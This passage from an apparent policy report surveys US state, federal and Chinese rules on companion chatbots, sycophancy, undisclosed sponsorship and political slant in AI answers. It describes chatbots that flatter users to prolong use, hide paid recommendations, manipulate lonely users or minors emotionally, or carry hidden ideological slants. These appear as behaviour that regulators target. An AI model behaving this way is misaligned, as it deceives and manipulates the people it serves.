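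The California and Washington laws may cover general-purpose assistants. Gluck notes that both define companions by what a chatbot can do, even if companionship isn't its main purpose. Oregon's definition is narrower because it depends on how the chatbot behaves.

Washington's law comes closest to regulating sycophancy, because its list of manipulative techniques includes excessive praise meant to create emotional attachment or prolong use. But the chatbot that Sun and Wang's participants rated most authentic agreed with people without praising them, so it probably wouldn't break the law even if the user were a teenager. The law also bars chatbots from telling minors that they need to buy something to maintain the relationship, but an ordinary sponsored recommendation wouldn't break that rule.

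Oregon prohibits an AI companion from misrepresenting its identity, capabilities or training data to a minor. The ban could cover some false claims of neutrality, but the list doesn't include hidden instructions or payments.

The California and Oregon laws let people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Washington allows suits through its general consumer protection law, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Someone whose opinion a chatbot shifted would have trouble using any of these laws, because none requires companion chatbots to be impartial.

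California added to its rules for minors in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law, which OpenAI supported, limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to have safety plans and alert parents to threats of self-harm. The time limits could reduce repeated exposure to a slanted chatbot, though the law has a different purpose.

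Other states have targeted particular kinds of deception or harm. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes a Tennessee law that prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, and a Nebraska law on safety and transparency that takes effect in July 2027. Utah's 2025 law is more relevant to hidden sales goals because it requires mental health chatbots to identify advertisements and disclose sponsors, but it doesn't apply to chatbots that recommend hotels or books.

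Texas has a provision on manipulating human behavior, but it covers only AI that someone intentionally uses to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. An early version of the bill included a broader ban modeled on the EU's.

### Federal pressure on state laws

No federal statute, regulation or court ruling appears to have displaced any of these state laws so far. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but President Trump's Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, set out several ways to challenge state AI rules. Tech Policy Press lists a Justice Department task force, a Federal Communications Commission proceeding on disclosure standards and the FTC's policy statement.

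Colorado's law on AI and discrimination has been the main target so far. According to PPC Land, the Justice Department joined a federal lawsuit over it in April 2026. Colorado enacted a revised version the next month. The FTC still cites that law as one that could push companies to distort their answers, and argues that federal law overrides state requirements that conflict with Section 5.

Sayyed thinks this argument fails by the FTC's own reasoning. If a clear disclosure prevents deception, a company can change its chatbot to comply with Colorado's law, tell users that it has done so, and obey both sets of rules. The privacy group EPIC (2026) goes further and argues that complying with a state law passed to protect consumers isn't deceptive at all.

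This argument is even weaker against the bot and companion laws. Telling users that they are talking to an AI doesn't make any answer less accurate. Washington's limit on praise does require changes to what a chatbot says, but the executive order, as Arnold & Porter (2026) quotes it, concerns laws that alter "truthful outputs", a term that would be hard to apply to flattery meant to keep a child talking.

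### Ideological neutrality in government purchases

The federal government has separate rules for AI that it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order Trump signed in July 2025, requires language models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

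That exception makes the order partly a disclosure rule. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing the ideological judgments in its system prompt, specifications or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding sensitive details such as the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works.

In guidance issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to add the neutrality requirements to new contracts and, where practicable, to existing ones. Vendors have to provide documents describing the model and its acceptable uses, and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies can also ask how a vendor instructed the model and tested it for bias, which could reveal a hidden slant if the vendor is honest.

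Critics object that the order lets officials define neutrality. Its examples of ideology include diversity programs, critical race theory and unconscious bias, all associated with the left. An official could therefore see a mention of systemic racism as bias but overlook an answer that leaned right.

The usual reply is that the order applies only to government procurement. A government can choose what its employees use, just as it can choose which textbooks to buy for its training courses, and developers can still sell other versions to everyone else. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government can decide what to fund but can't use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded program.

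This is a good defense of the order as written. It's less reassuring in practice, because a separate model for the government is expensive to maintain and a developer might prefer to change the one it sells to the public. The FTC's proposal also weakens the defense by applying a similar idea of neutrality to consumer products. Sayyed notes that the proposal's examples of improper steering, such as promoting equity, also come from one side of politics.

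### When a rule against slant restricts speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate speech, but courts haven't settled how far it protects a chatbot's answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a company's choices in selecting and presenting other people's posts can be protected expression, but it did not decide whether training an AI model can be too. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a companion chatbot's output as speech.

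If courts protect chatbots' answers, a general requirement that those answers be balanced would probably be unconstitutional. If a law fined companies whose chatbots gave slanted answers about rent control, for example, officials would have to decide which arguments a fair answer must include, and a company could be punished for favoring the wrong side. In 1974, the Supreme Court struck down a similar rule for newspapers, a Florida law that required them to print replies from candidates they had criticized.

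The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the FTC's proposal would let the agency judge which AI answers are accurate enough. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the agency's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress restricted its powers.

The FTC's best answer is that it would punish the false promise, not the opinion. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims, so free speech is no defense for a company that falsely sells a chatbot as impartial. But if the company promised only "unbiased answers", the FTC may have to define bias to prove the promise false, which brings back the original problem. A promise that no one has paid for the chatbot's political answers or told the chatbot how to answer political questions would be much easier to test.

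Rules on undisclosed sponsorship are safer because they concern a fact, such as whether a company accepted money to recommend a hotel. A label can disclose the payment without changing the recommendation. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, the government has more freedom to require advertising disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. The court has also upheld requirements to say who paid for political advertisements.

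The wording of a disclosure still matters. "A hotel paid for this recommendation" is a fact, but a company required to say that its chatbot "puts ideology before truth" would be repeating the government's opinion of its product. Sayyed recommends that the FTC accept factual descriptions of a chatbot's objectives and limits.

Unpaid political instructions are the hardest case. If a chatbot's owner tells it to favor a party, the company could disclose that instruction too. But a newspaper owner can give editors similar instructions without announcing them, and a court might see a disclosure requirement as interference with editorial decisions. American law may therefore allow an owner's hidden political slant, as long as the company doesn't claim to be neutral, while prohibiting the same slant when someone has secretly paid for it.

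### China's rules on human-like AI

On April 10, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued interim measures on human-like AI services, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The measures took effect on July 15. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that companion chatbots and digital avatars had raised concerns about emotional dependence and manipulation, particularly among minors and older adults. China's earlier rules for generative AI gave little guidance on these concerns.

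Chinese regulators had published draft rules in December 2025. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) describes the rules as targeting products that simulate human personalities and emotions. The draft prohibited harming users' mental health through emotional manipulation and using misleading information or "emotional traps" to lead people into unreasonable decisions. It also barred providers from designing products to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them dependent.

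The draft also required providers to tell users that they were talking to an AI, remind them to take a break after two hours and let them leave easily. Minors would have needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companions. The draft banned services that imitated the relatives of older users.

These proposals went further than the American state laws because their ban on emotional manipulation also protected adults. Unlike the EU's ban, the provision on unreasonable decisions didn't require significant harm. It could have covered a companion that used a lonely person's affection to sell them something, even if the purchase was small. But "unreasonable" leaves officials a lot of discretion. A chatbot that slants its answers in a plain, impersonal tone also might not count as human-like in the first place.

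The same draft contained political restrictions, barring content that endangered national security or involved illegal religious activities, as well as obscenity, gambling and violence. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A national standard also calls for developers to test their models on questions the models should refuse, and for the models to refuse at least 95% of them.

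These demands can produce a hidden slant that rules against manipulation might otherwise prevent. A chatbot may present the government's position on Taiwan as settled fact, and a user who sees only that answer can't tell what the developer removed or which arguments the model learned to avoid. The rules are public, so many users in China presumably know that chatbots operate under political limits, but they can't tell from that how a particular answer would have differed without those limits.
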